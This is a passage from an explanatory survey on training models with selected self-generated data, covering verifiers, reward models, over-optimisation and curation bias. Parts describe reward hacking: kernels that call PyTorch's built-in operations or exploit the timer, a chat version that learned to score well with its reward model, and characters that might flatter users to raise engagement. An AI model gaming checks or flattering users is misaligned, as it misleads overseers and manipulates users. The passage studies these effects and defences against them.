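| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

A version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger, fine-tuned on answers alone, scored 73.0% on CommonsenseQA. Zelikman and colleagues ran the loop until accuracy levelled off and reported the best results, which may slightly overstate STaR's performance. On GSM8K, the hints produced usable solutions for only 0.5% of the training problems, so they could hardly have helped much. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start the loop even on arithmetic because it had too little coverage. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that this kind of training often makes a model less well calibrated, meaning that its confidence is a worse guide to its accuracy.

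Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tried a similar loop on Google's larger PaLM 2 models in *Beyond Human Data*. Their method, ReST-EM, gives no hints and samples many solutions to each problem. They drew 32 solutions for each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, and 64 for each of 2,342 introductory programming problems from the APPS collection. A program compared the mathematical answers with a key and ran the code on test cases. To limit the overrepresentation of easy problems, they kept at most ten correct solutions per problem. Without this cap, a MATH problem that the model solves 90% of the time would contribute nine times as many solutions as one it solves 10% of the time. The cap reduces that ratio to about 3 to 1.

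The "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between reweighting a model's outputs by their rewards and fitting the model to the result. With rewards of 1 and 0, a perfect first round would remove every wrong answer, so more rounds can help only because real rounds are imperfect. Samples miss some correct solutions, which the retrained model may find. On MATH, the larger PaLM 2 model reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three, while a single round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%.

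ReST-EM raised test accuracy by about 6 percentage points on both MATH and APPS, and by slightly more for larger models than for smaller ones. Rounds after the first added little on MATH, and the second round lowered test accuracy on APPS. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, so Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, which would affect APPS more because it has a third as many problems.

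Fine-tuning on the model's own solutions also worked better than fine-tuning on solutions written by people. That comparison was not quite fair, because the human data had one solution per problem and the model's data had up to ten. Singh and colleagues therefore took about 5,000 problems that the model had solved and trained on one solution to each, written either by a person or by the model. The model's solutions still gave better results. They suggest that a model learns more easily from text resembling what it already produces. But the smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from the larger model's solutions, which covered more of the problems, than from its own, so resemblance was not the only thing that mattered.

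ReST-EM also raised pass@k at every number of attempts tested, unlike much of the training at issue in the pass@k dispute. When the answer was chosen by majority vote over 64 attempts, accuracy on MATH rose from 44.0% to 48.8%.

### Checked data in current models

Developers now combine filtered solutions with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, describes one such combination. The company trained a preliminary model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, mainly using automatic checks of its final answers. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched languages.

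For DeepSeek-R1, the developers built a dataset of selected outputs partway through training. They sampled several solutions to each prompt from a reinforcement learning checkpoint and kept only the correct ones. Where a simple rule could not check an answer, another of the company's models compared it with a reference answer. They also discarded solutions that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which they added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. They then fine-tuned the base model on the combined set for two passes and finished with another stage of reinforcement learning.

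As in STaR and ReST-EM, DeepSeek used the selected solutions to train the base model rather than the checkpoint that had written them. Starting from the base model lets developers keep the solutions that reinforcement learning found and gives them a chance to filter out bad habits it produced. DeepSeek also trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 examples, a process called distillation.

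*MusaCoder* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar sequence at Moore Threads, a Chinese maker of graphics processors (GPUs). The models write GPU kernels, the low-level programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on the chip. For each task, the model receives a reference program in PyTorch, a common software library for neural networks, and must write a kernel that computes the same thing, preferably faster. The developers fine-tuned two open-weight Qwen models, first on a broad collection of examples and then on each model's own correct kernels, before training them with reinforcement learning. The table shows the larger model's results on KernelBench, in percent.

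| Model | At least one of 8 kernels correct | Average share correct | Correct and over 1.1 times as fast as PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B at the start | 67.2 | 35.6 | 3.4 |
| After both fine-tuning stages | 84.8 | 79.4 | 6.3 |
| After reinforcement learning | 93.2 | 88.6 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, for comparison | 87.2 | 77.3 | 11.8 |

The gain from the first row to the second is only partly self-improvement, because the first fine-tuning stage also used open-source code and documentation. The later gain is closer to self-improvement, because in the reinforcement learning stage the model trained on its own kernels, with rewards from a system that compiled and ran them.

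Answer checking requires problems, which people usually have to write. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead has one model both write the problems and solve them. Each problem concerns a short Python program. The model must predict the program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. Running the code checks the answer in all three cases.

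The model also gets a reward for the problems it writes. The reward for a problem is 1 − s, where s is the share of the model's attempts that solve it, but the reward is zero if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. A problem solved in one of eight attempts therefore earns 0.875. This steers the model toward hard problems that it solves only some of the time.

*Absolute Zero* applied this to a 7-billion-parameter coding model from the Qwen2.5 family. The model's average score rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming benchmarks and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics benchmarks. The method needs no human-written problems, but the model had already learned from a great deal of human text. In 2026, Cowsik and colleagues avoided this earlier training by starting self-play from random weights, though only with very small models.

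MusaCoder also generated part of its problem set automatically, using NNSmith, a tool that assembles valid PyTorch computations at random. Running each computation gives the correct output for checking the kernel meant to replace it.

### Variety among accepted answers

A checker often accepts several different solutions to the same problem, so the developer must decide how many to keep. Cheng and colleagues at first kept only the best kernel for each task. Fine-tuning on these kernels made the model better at the task format, but the entropy of its output fell to about a tenth of its previous value. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over the possible continuations. For two equally likely continuations, a drop of this size would change the split from 50–50 to roughly 99 to 1.

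This matters for the reinforcement learning that follows, because GRPO gets no information about correctness from a group of attempts that all receive the same reward. If a model succeeds half the time, eight independent attempts will all succeed or all fail less than 1% of the time. But if the model writes nearly the same program at every attempt, the results will nearly always agree.

Cheng and colleagues therefore grouped the correct kernels by structure, for example by how they divided the work among the chip's processing threads. For each task, they kept four to eight varied kernels and trained on one chosen at random in each pass through the data. Without this entire stage, the average share of correct kernels before reinforcement learning fell from 79.4% to 75.1%, and the share of tasks with at least one correct kernel in eight fell from 84.8% to 82.6%. Because the comparison removed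 the whole stage, it does not separate the benefit of keeping several kernels from the benefit of fine-tuning on correct kernels at all. The Hex experiment made a cleaner comparison between two networks, and the one that learned the search's whole spread of moves beat the one that learned only the search's first choice.

Developers can also increase variety when they draw the samples. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) appends a new set of random vectors to the model's input for every attempt. The vectors carry no information about the problem, but they change which tokens are likely at the start of a solution, and different openings can lead to different methods.

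In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct made eight attempts at each of 32,737 problems that it had solved at most once in four earlier tries. It solved 24% of the problems at least once with ordinary sampling and 50% with sampling that used random vectors. The researchers then fine-tuned the model separately on the correct solutions from each method and tested it without the vectors. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 40.3% before training, 42.1% after training on the ordinary samples and 43.8% after training on the random-vector samples, which were more varied.

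The comparison of sampling methods somewhat favours the random vectors, because the researchers chose the problems on which ordinary sampling had done badly. The more varied method also produced more training data, so variety may not explain all the extra gain. Both versions of the model still improved on average, even though its developers had already trained it heavily on mathematics.

### Learning from wrong attempts

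Rejection sampling discards every failed attempt, including those that show a common mistake. Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, turn some of these failures into training data with a method called trajectory fusion. A fused example contains one or more wrong attempts, each followed by a short stock remark that marks the error, and ends with a correct solution. The number of wrong attempts in an example is

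k = min(k_max, α × r × u), rounded down,

where r is the share of attempts that failed, u is the number of different wrong answers among them, k_max is an upper limit and α is a constant. With α = 1, eight failures in sixteen attempts with four different wrong answers would add two wrong attempts to the example. If all eight had given the same wrong answer, the formula would add none.

Deng and colleagues sampled the attempts from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and used them to train other models, so their experiments test distillation, not self-improvement. They compared training on fused examples with training on the same correct solutions alone. For Llama 3 8B trained on 100,000 examples, fusion raised accuracy on MATH from 48.5% to 51.4% and on OlympiadBench from 14.5% to 20.2%. It made almost no difference on GSM8K, which has easier problems (76.9% and 77.3%).

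Training on varied mistakes worked better than training on repeated ones. In a further test with the same average number of wrong attempts per example, accuracy on MATH was 43.2% when the attempts had different wrong answers and 40.7% when they all had the most common wrong answer. Allowing up to four wrong attempts per example worked better than allowing one or two, but allowing six brought no additional gain.

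Some of the benefit may have come from extra text, since fused examples are longer than correct solutions alone. Results on small tests also call for caution. In one comparison, fusion raised single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 from 16.7% to 23.3%, a gain of two problems out of 30, but the average over sixteen attempts was 15.6% with both methods.

Wrong solutions can also help train a verifier to select answers. V-STaR, an extension of STaR, trains one this way alongside the generator. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, reports that V-STaR improved test accuracy by 4% to 17% on programming and mathematics benchmarks.

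If all eight attempts at a task fail, MusaCoder may store one failed program with its error messages and later ask the model to repair it. In short training runs, this recovered about 16% of such tasks for an 8-billion-parameter model and 28% for a 9-billion-parameter one. Removing these retries lowered the share of KernelBench tasks with at least one correct kernel in eight attempts from 93.2% to 88.6%.

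Like STaR's hint, an error message gives the model information it did not have when it failed. But STaR's hint is the correct answer, so the model can pass the check by copying it, while repeating an error message will not make a broken program run.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Checking solutions against an answer key tests only the final answer, so solutions with bad reasoning can pass, and more of them pass when the answer is easy to guess. CommonsenseQA offers five options per question, so a random guess succeeds 20% of the time. If GPT-J either reasoned soundly and reached the right answer or reasoned badly and in effect guessed, about 21 points of its initial 36.6% accuracy would come from sound reasoning and 16 from luck. About 43% of the accepted solutions would then contain bad reasoning.

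When used to judge reasoning, this answer key has φ = 1 and ψ = 0.2 in the notation of the previous section, so selection multiplies the odds of sound reasoning by five. With true-or-false questions, ψ is 0.5 and selection only doubles the odds. Drawing more samples per question can let through more unsound reasoning. If the model cannot solve a five-option question and guesses at random, ten samples will include at least one right answer 89% of the time, and the filter will keep it.

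Zelikman and colleagues saw something like this when they sampled at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. More solutions reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse than those trained on low-temperature samples without hints. When the task was addition, the written working eventually became meaningless. They list filtering out bad reasoning on easily guessed questions as an open problem.

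Hints raise ψ too, perhaps almost to 1, because they give the model the answer that will pass. Singh and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that hints substantially increased the number of right answers with incorrect reasoning, and left hints out of ReST-EM. PaLM 2 did well with extra sampling and no hints, whereas hints helped GPT-J and extra sampling hurt it. One plausible reason is that PaLM 2 was a much stronger model and worked on problems whose answers are hard to guess, so its additional right answers more often came from sound reasoning.

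The filter can still improve reasoning on average. Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 people to rank explanations for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training. The raters were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's explanation above the original model's than the reverse. They also preferred the trained model's explanations to ones written by people, which Zelikman and colleagues take as a sign that good explanations are hard to get from people.

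The most thorough remedy is to check every step. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the ones before it, so two errors cannot cancel out as they did in the example of 17 × 24 + 9. This works only for problems translated into Lean's language, and if the translation is wrong, a valid proof may not solve the original problem.

### Programs that pass their tests

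A faulty program can also pass every test by luck if the tests leave out the inputs on which it fails. If a bug affects 5% of inputs, the program will pass 12 random tests about 54% of the time, but 200 random tests only about 0.004% of the time.

In 2022, while developing AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, DeepMind measured how many model-written programs were wrong despite passing all the available tests. Its researchers read samples of these programs and found that about 60% were wrong for APPS and 30% for HumanEval, two widely used benchmarks. For their own collection of contest problems, they altered existing inputs to create more tests, raising the average from about 12 per problem to about 200. The share of passing programs that were wrong fell from 62% to 4%.

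ReST-EM also used APPS as its programming dataset. Singh and colleagues attribute the drop in performance in the second round to overfitting on a small set of problems, but weak tests could have contributed by letting faulty programs into the training data.

Adding more random tests does little to catch bugs that appear only in unusual cases. For its training data, MusaCoder therefore used language models to write tests with empty inputs, extreme values and awkward array sizes. It ran the PyTorch reference program on each test and discarded any test that crashed the program or gave unstable results. The program's outputs on the remaining tests served as the correct answers, so the language models supplied only the inputs.

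A program can also produce correct outputs on every input without doing the task. The simplest trick in kernel writing is to call PyTorch's built-in matrix multiplication instead of writing a kernel for it. Other tricks exploit the speed measurement, for instance by starting work that continues after the timer has stopped.

Cheng and colleagues' checking system records which PyTorch operations a program runs and permits only harmless ones, such as reading an array's size. It measures speed only after a program passes the correctness and legality checks, waits for the chip to finish before stopping the timer, and flags implausibly large speed-ups. A program that uses a forbidden operation gets a reward of −1, the same as one that fails to compile. A partly correct program gets between −0.5 and 0, and a fully correct one gets at least 1, plus a capped bonus for speed. The cap limits how much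 the model can gain from any timing trick the checks miss.

Cheng and colleagues report that these penalties steered the model toward writing its own kernels instead of using PyTorch's built-in operations. Their comparisons remove other parts of the training system one at a time but keep the checks, so they do not measure how much the model would have cheated without the checks.

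## Selection by people and reward models

Most requests to a generative model have no correct answer to check the output against. No program can decide whether a picture is beautiful or a letter of condolence is tactful, so the selector has to be a person or a model that predicts what people would choose. Preferences cover far more tasks than checking programs do, but an output can win a comparison for reasons that have little to do with quality.

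### Picks that users make anyway

Midjourney's users pick their favourite of four pictures in a public channel on the chat service Discord. *JourneyDB* (Sun, Pan et al., 2023) collected 4,692,751 pictures from this channel, with about 1.7 million different prompts. Recording a choice among four pictures takes 2 bits, so if each picture represents one choice, the choices total about 1.2 megabytes. The prompts, which people wrote, add more information.

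The collection shows that users' picks reach public datasets in large numbers. Sun and colleagues built it to test how well models understand generated pictures, so it does not show that training on the picks improves a generator. A picked picture also may not match its prompt. For the test set, 40 annotators deleted prompt words that the pictures did not depict.

When all four pictures are bad, a user who enlarges the best one still adds a bad picture to the dataset. People also choose which outputs to publish, and they do so for many reasons. They share pictures that are strange or funny, fill websites with generated text because it costs almost nothing, and circulate propaganda because it persuades. Training on published outputs makes a model more likely to produce outputs with the qualities that got them published. In an essay, Gwern expected people to share good outputs and mock bad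 ones, but a dataset that stores the pictures without the comments loses that distinction.

*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) describes a safety risk in letting users' behaviour decide which outputs enter the next training set. That behaviour acts as a reward function that developers did not write and can hardly control, and it could conflict with safety training. For example, if users save replies that comply with dangerous requests and abandon conversations that end in refusals, a model trained on the saved replies would learn to comply.

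A small group's taste can also spread widely through selected data. Ferbach and colleagues point out that LAION-Aesthetics, a public collection of attractive pictures, includes generated ones that a reward model selected. That reward model learned from ratings in another dataset, whose raters were mostly educated people from rich Western democracies, according to its documentation.

### How a reward model selects

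Developers who select outputs deliberately usually start with comparisons. An annotator reads two replies to the same prompt and marks the better one. The reward model gives each reply a score r, and training adjusts the scores until the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

predicts the annotators' choices as well as possible. If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people prefer A 73% of the time. A lead of three points raises this to 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing.

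Once trained, the reward model can score new outputs far more cheaply than people can. In best-of-n fine-tuning, the developer trains the generator on the outputs the reward model scores highest.

Meta used this method to train Llama 2, a family of open-weight chatbots that Touvron, Martin and colleagues described in *Llama 2* (2023). Annotators supplied more than a million comparisons over several months, and Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Meta produced five successive versions of the chatbot. The first four used only best-of-n selection, which Meta called rejection sampling, and the fifth added reinforcement learning. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated candidates. The smaller models trained on its selected replies, so their gains came from distillation.

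Meta's reward models scored Llama 2's replies higher than ChatGPT's from the third version onward. But the same reward models had selected the training data, and the lead was smaller when GPT-4 judged the replies. The third version became worse at writing rhyming poems after training only on samples from the version before it. Meta fixed this by adding back the best samples from earlier versions.

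By 2024, reward models were filtering most of the data that some developers used to turn a base model into a chatbot. Nvidia's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) states that models generated more than 98% of this data and people annotated only about 20,000 examples. The reward model scored replies on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness, and Nvidia used it to discard weak conversations and rank pairs of replies. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, the reward model chose the right reply 87% of the time, compared with 54% for a language model acting as judge. Nemotron-4 is not a pure case of self-improvement, because another company's model, Mixtral, wrote some of the early data.

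### Meta's chat characters

The best-documented recent case also comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The developers wanted conversations that people would choose to continue. They started from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. In each cycle, they deployed a model, collected conversations, had trained annotators compare pairs of replies, trained reward models on the comparisons, and used the reward models to build the next version.

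For fine-tuning, they sampled several replies to each prompt from real conversations and kept the highest-scoring one if its score passed a fixed threshold. Comparisons within a prompt determine only the differences between scores, so training does not guarantee that the threshold represents the same quality for every prompt. They rebuilt this dataset for every version of the model, which kept the selected outputs close to what the current model would produce. They also discarded comparisons between replies that differed too much in length or number of emojis, because the reward model might have learned to reward length or emojis.

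Users' behaviour played a smaller part. The developers trained models to predict five reactions, including emoji responses and written feedback, and used two of these models to select fine-tuning data. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, and the other whether the user would give a thumbs-up. Nie and colleagues found that behavioural data remained noisy even after heavy filtering, whereas they could control the quality of annotators' comparisons.

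After the public launch in July 2024, Meta tested each of eight new versions for a week, randomly assigning users to the new version or the current one. It measured breadth (how regularly users engaged at all) and depth (how much those who engaged used the characters). Seven of the eight raised both. The table shows two of the most successful versions and the one that failed.

| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
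|---|---|---|
| 11 | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |

Over the whole project, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. Before the launch, human judges preferred the third version to GPT-4o in 37.4% of comparisons and the seventh in 46.2%.

The random assignment makes this strong evidence that the new versions changed what users did. It is weaker evidence about the effect of selection alone, because each version also went through reinforcement learning and other training. A larger model with 405 billion parameters supplied some of the candidate replies, so the training was partly distillation. Engagement is also an ambiguous goal, since a character could raise both measures by flattering users or making them reluctant to leave.

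### Models that judge their own replies

Collecting comparisons is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried having the model judge its own outputs. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues began with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and a few thousand human-written examples of replies and ratings. The model wrote four replies to each new prompt and scored each out of five. Training then made the highest-scoring reply more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely. Over three versions, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by a GPT-4 model, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. Its rankings of replies also came slightly closer to human rankings.

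The average reply also more than doubled in length, from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, and judges of chatbots tend to favour long replies. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) repeated the method using a score that corrects for length. This score fell from 26.74% to 24.01% as training continued, which suggests that some of the apparent improvement came only from longer replies. The paper's remedy, training the model so that two ways of extracting its preferences agreed, produced larger gains, while scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics barely changed.

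Later work found other weaknesses. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that the original method performs poorly on mathematical reasoning and proposes having the model judge each step instead of the whole solution. Also, as a model improves, its best and worst replies become more alike, so it learns less from comparing them. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) keeps them far apart by taking the rejected replies from an earlier version of the model and the chosen ones from a later version. This method outperformed standard self-rewarding in fewer rounds, but it cannot work if standard self-rewarding produces no improvement.

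*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the influence of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. In the proof, the model first becomes consistent with itself and then improves. But a self-consistent model can still be inaccurate. A model that judges only its own replies receives no new information about what people want, so systematic errors in its first judgements can persist.

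### Over-optimisation

A reward model only approximates people's preferences, and strong selection picks outputs for which the approximation is poor. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). To avoid paying for human judgements at every step, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on comparisons labelled by the gold model. As they optimised outputs for a proxy's score, that score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

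For best-of-n, the change in the gold score closely followed the formula

gain = d × (a − b × d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and a and b depend on the proxy. The gain is largest at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Suppose the peak comes at 1,024 samples per prompt, where the KL divergence is 5.93 nats. Sixteen samples would then already deliver 80% of the largest possible gain. Losing the whole gain would take a divergence of about 24 nats, which corresponds to roughly 50 billion samples per prompt. One round of best-of-n can therefore waste effort but seldom does great harm. Reinforcement learning and repeated rounds of selection can move a model much further.

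Gao and colleagues tested several remedies. Larger proxies and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model, so it worked no better than stopping early.

Another remedy is to collect new comparisons of the improved model's outputs and retrain the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds of reinforcement learning. The generator had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model again stood in for people. After the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200 nats. With retrained proxies, it stayed positive even at high divergences.

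Results depended heavily on what the developer carried over from one round to the next. Training each proxy on the pooled comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones. Averaging several proxies helped little when the proxies were small, and more when they were larger. Restarting the generator from the original model in every round was the safest choice. Generators that continued from the previous round's model over-optimised again in round two, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Even the best combination stopped improving after about three rounds and left some over-optimisation. Wolf and colleagues used very small models, and their gold model may miss flaws that the proxies also miss but real people would notice.

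The failure of version 12 of Meta's chat characters looks like the same effect in a commercial product. On prompts from ordinary users, the reward model scored the new version's replies above the old version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testers, the new version won only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to score well with the reward model on the kind of conversation it was trained on. They then capped the reward model's win rate at 65%, with a target of 60%, and the next three versions raised engagement again. The rule is plausible and easy to apply, but there was no comparison group, so the three later successes don't establish that it caused the recovery.

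### Bias from a selector that looks neutral

A selector can favour one kind of output even when nobody intended it to. Ferbach and colleagues showed this on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and ships. They first trained an image generator on 50,000 real pictures. In each round they then generated 50,000 new pictures, used a classifier with 92% accuracy to select 2,500 of them, and retrained the generator on those.

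In one test, the selector favoured pictures that the classifier rated as likely to be aeroplanes, and after ten rounds the generator produced almost nothing else. In another, the selector favoured any picture that the classifier was confident about, whatever its class. A classifier is more confident about some classes than others, so this rule, which may seem to select only for quality, also favoured certain classes. The shares of the ten classes drifted further apart with every round.

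Small differences can cause this because they compound with each round. Suppose a generator makes two kinds of picture equally often, and one kind has a selection weight 10% higher. If selections are made from large batches, that kind's share rises from 50% to 72% after ten rounds. The individual pictures need not get worse. In the experiment, a larger share of the pictures came to resemble real ones, while the collection as a whole became less like the real collection.

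The remedy that Ferbach and colleagues tested was to mix real pictures back in at every round, two for each selected one. The classes then stayed roughly equal in size, and the average reward still rose before levelling off. For an idealised model, they also prove a limit on the drift. Let λ be the number of selected outputs for each real one, and let the curator pick one output from K. No output can then become more than

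1 / (1 − λ(K − 1))

times as common as it is in the real data, provided that λ is below 1/(K − 1). With picks from four and one selected picture for every nine real ones, the limit is 1.5. The guarantee disappears once selected pictures make up a quarter of the training data. Real data also limits the benefit, because it keeps pulling the model back toward outputs of average quality.

### Malicious curators

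A company could also pay people to make bad choices on a competitor's platform. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, analyse this case. Let w be the weight that honest users give an output, v the weight that malicious users give it, and m the malicious share of users. With choices from large batches, their formula for the new distribution implies that one round changes the average of w by

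(1 − m) × Var(w)/E[w] + m × Cov(w, v)/E[v].

The first term is the gain from honest selection. The second term is negative if malicious users tend to pick what honest users dislike. In the earlier example of short, detailed and polished replies, honest selection raised the average weight by 0.525. If a fifth of the users always picked short replies, the gain would shrink to 0.30. Nearly half of all users would have to do this to turn the gain into a loss.

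The attack in the experiments was much more effective. Wei and Zhang simulated users of a CIFAR-10 generator whose rewards ranged from 10 for aeroplanes, their favourite class, down to 1 for trucks. The attacker could reverse 20% of the comparisons and chose the ones that would do the most damage. After one round of selection, the average reward was 6.36 without the attack and between 5.47 and 5.65 with it, depending on which of five methods the attacker used to choose comparisons. A generator that made all ten classes equally often would score 5.5, so the attacks removed almost all the benefit of selection. Over more rounds, the reward kept falling, and the generator produced mostly the classes that users liked least.

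Reversing 20% of the comparisons at random did much less harm. The reward rose slightly at first and then fluctuated, with large differences between runs. Targeted attacks probably did more damage than the formula suggests because a reward model made the final selection. A few well-chosen comparisons can change the model's scores for every picture. If users picked the pictures directly, a malicious user would affect only their own picks.

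Adding real pictures at several proportions moved the mix of classes back toward that of the real data, but it did not move the generator toward what users wanted. Wei and Zhang discuss screening out suspicious comparisons but did not test it. Such a screen might remove genuine minority preferences, and their attack already avoids changes that would make the reward model look abnormal. However, the attacker must know what the competitor's users like and be able to obtain samples from the competitor's model.

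### Models that train on one another's outputs

Training data from the internet may include outputs that other companies' users picked. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, studied two image generators, one whose users preferred warm colours and one whose users preferred cool colours. In each round, both generators trained on 8,000 pictures, half real and half selected from the generators' outputs. The researchers then gave the warm generator 2,000 extra selected pictures per round and compared the results after 54 rounds.

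Adding more selected pictures raised the warm generator's reward when at most 30% of its synthetic pictures came from the cool generator. It lowered the reward in a setting where the cool generator supplied a larger share. Many of the selected pictures in that setting suited the other group's taste, so adding more of them trained the warm generator toward that taste. The reward fell even though real pictures made up half of the original training data. However, the extra pictures reduced that share to 40%, which may have contributed to the fall.

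Zhang and colleagues argue that interaction between models can reverse the effect of selection even when the selected data favor better outputs. Their worked example, which links a text model and an image model, does not fully support this. With its numbers, a change that passes through both models and back can grow by a factor of 1.64 each time, so repeated training would never reach the stable point that the calculation assumes. A separate simulation supports the related claim that more curation for one model can lower the other's reward when the two influence each other strongly.

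The experiments showed that reducing the share of data from the other model could restore the benefit of curation. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough real data, both models stabilize, and the gap between their final rewards and those of models trained only on real data is at most proportional to the synthetic share. They propose using small test changes to estimate whether more curation would help or hurt, but the necessary quantities are hard to measure in large models.

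Developers can also miss conflicts of this kind if they test a model only on its intended task. In one test, two small language models, one assigned to summarise long articles and the other to paraphrase short texts, each trained only on data from the other. Their scores on their own tasks barely changed, but their behaviour on each other's texts shifted considerably.

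## Telling the effect of selection from other reasons synthetic data helps

When a model improves after training on synthetic data, selection is often only one possible cause. A stronger model may have written the data and passed on its knowledge. The data may restate human documents, so the information comes from people. The developer may have added new practice tasks, or given the generator tools, such as a search engine, that supply facts it lacked. Training can also teach a model to put its answer where the test looks for it, which raises the score without making the model better at the task. A filter can also select for presentation, as DeepSeek-R1's did by selecting for readability as well as correctness.

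| Other cause of improvement | How an experiment can rule it out |
|---|---|
| A stronger model wrote the data | Have the same model generate the data and train on it |
| The data restate human documents | Give the comparison model rewrites of the same documents |
| The data contain new tasks | Give the comparison model the same tasks |
| Tools supplied missing facts | Allow the same tools for both datasets |
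| Training taught the answer format | Test the original model with a good prompt, and train a comparison model on format alone |

### The Phi models

Several of these causes acted together in Phi, a series of small language models from Microsoft. Starting in 2023, Microsoft trained them on web text mixed with synthetic "textbooks", which explain a topic step by step. According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), a study by the data company DatologyAI, Phi models with fewer than 2 billion parameters outperformed models up to ten times larger. *BeyondWeb* classes Phi among the methods that generate training text from the knowledge of a powerful model, such as GPT-4. Phi's success was therefore largely distillation, and comparing it with larger models trained on different data cannot show how much any selection contributed.

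The textbook style alone does not explain the success either. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) had Mistral-7B, a much weaker model than GPT-4, write textbooks on topics taken from the web. Models trained only on these textbooks predicted held-out text notably worse than models trained on ordinary web pages. However, the test texts contained no code or mathematics, and the Phi-4 developers (2024) argued that synthetic data mainly helps reasoning. They also acknowledged that it can leave a model with weaker factual knowledge.

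*BeyondWeb* tested whether the larger model's knowledge was necessary by comparing Cosmopedia, an open dataset of textbooks, blog posts and stories written by a large model, with model-written summaries of web pages. The summaries were equally useful as training data, so much of Cosmopedia's benefit may come from packing more information into each sentence.

### Rewritten web pages

Most recent work on synthetic data for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, rewrites existing documents. Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on web pages, synthetic text and mixtures of the two. Mistral-7B rewrote the pages in clear, encyclopaedic English or as questions and answers. Models trained only on rewritten pages learned no faster than models trained on web pages. But models trained on one third rewritten pages and two thirds web pages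 reached the same error five to ten times faster when the data budget was large.

In a finer search, the best share of clear-English rewrites was about 30%. For questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50% in small training runs toward 30% in larger ones. For textbooks, it was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale.

Kang and colleagues filtered the generated text only lightly, so selecting good outputs can hardly explain the speed-up. Copying a stronger model does not fully explain it either. Among the Llama 3 models they tested as rewriters, the 8-billion-parameter model produced better training data than the 3-billion one, but the 70-billion model did no better than the 8-billion one and did worse on clear-English rewrites.

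*BeyondWeb* compared several synthetic datasets. Each made up 40% of the training text, and web pages made up the other 60%. The table gives average accuracy on 14 benchmarks, in percent.

| Training data | 1-billion-parameter model | 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages only | 50.7 | 53.5 |
| With pages rewritten as questions and answers | 52.5 | 55.3 |
| With Cosmopedia | 52.2 | 55.8 |
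| With Nvidia's Nemotron-Synth rewrites | 54.3 | 58.8 |
| With BeyondWeb rewrites | 57.4 | 60.8 |

Selection here mostly meant choosing which human documents to rewrite. The BeyondWeb dataset started from better web pages than the question-and-answer dataset and rewrote them in more varied ways, so the table doesn't show how much each difference contributed. DatologyAI sells data curation, which gives it an interest in the result.

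### Rewriting without a stronger teacher

The generator in Kang and colleagues' main experiments was larger than any of the models that trained on its text, so distillation could still account for some of the gain. Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto (2025), in *Self-Improvement via Synthetic Data Augmentation*, ruled this out by using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as both generator and student. The model rewrote a small collection of documents hundreds of times and trained on the rewrites. Its accuracy on QuALITY, a set of questions about those documents, rose by 16.6 points. Training on the original documents for the same number of tokens raised it by at most 3.5 points.

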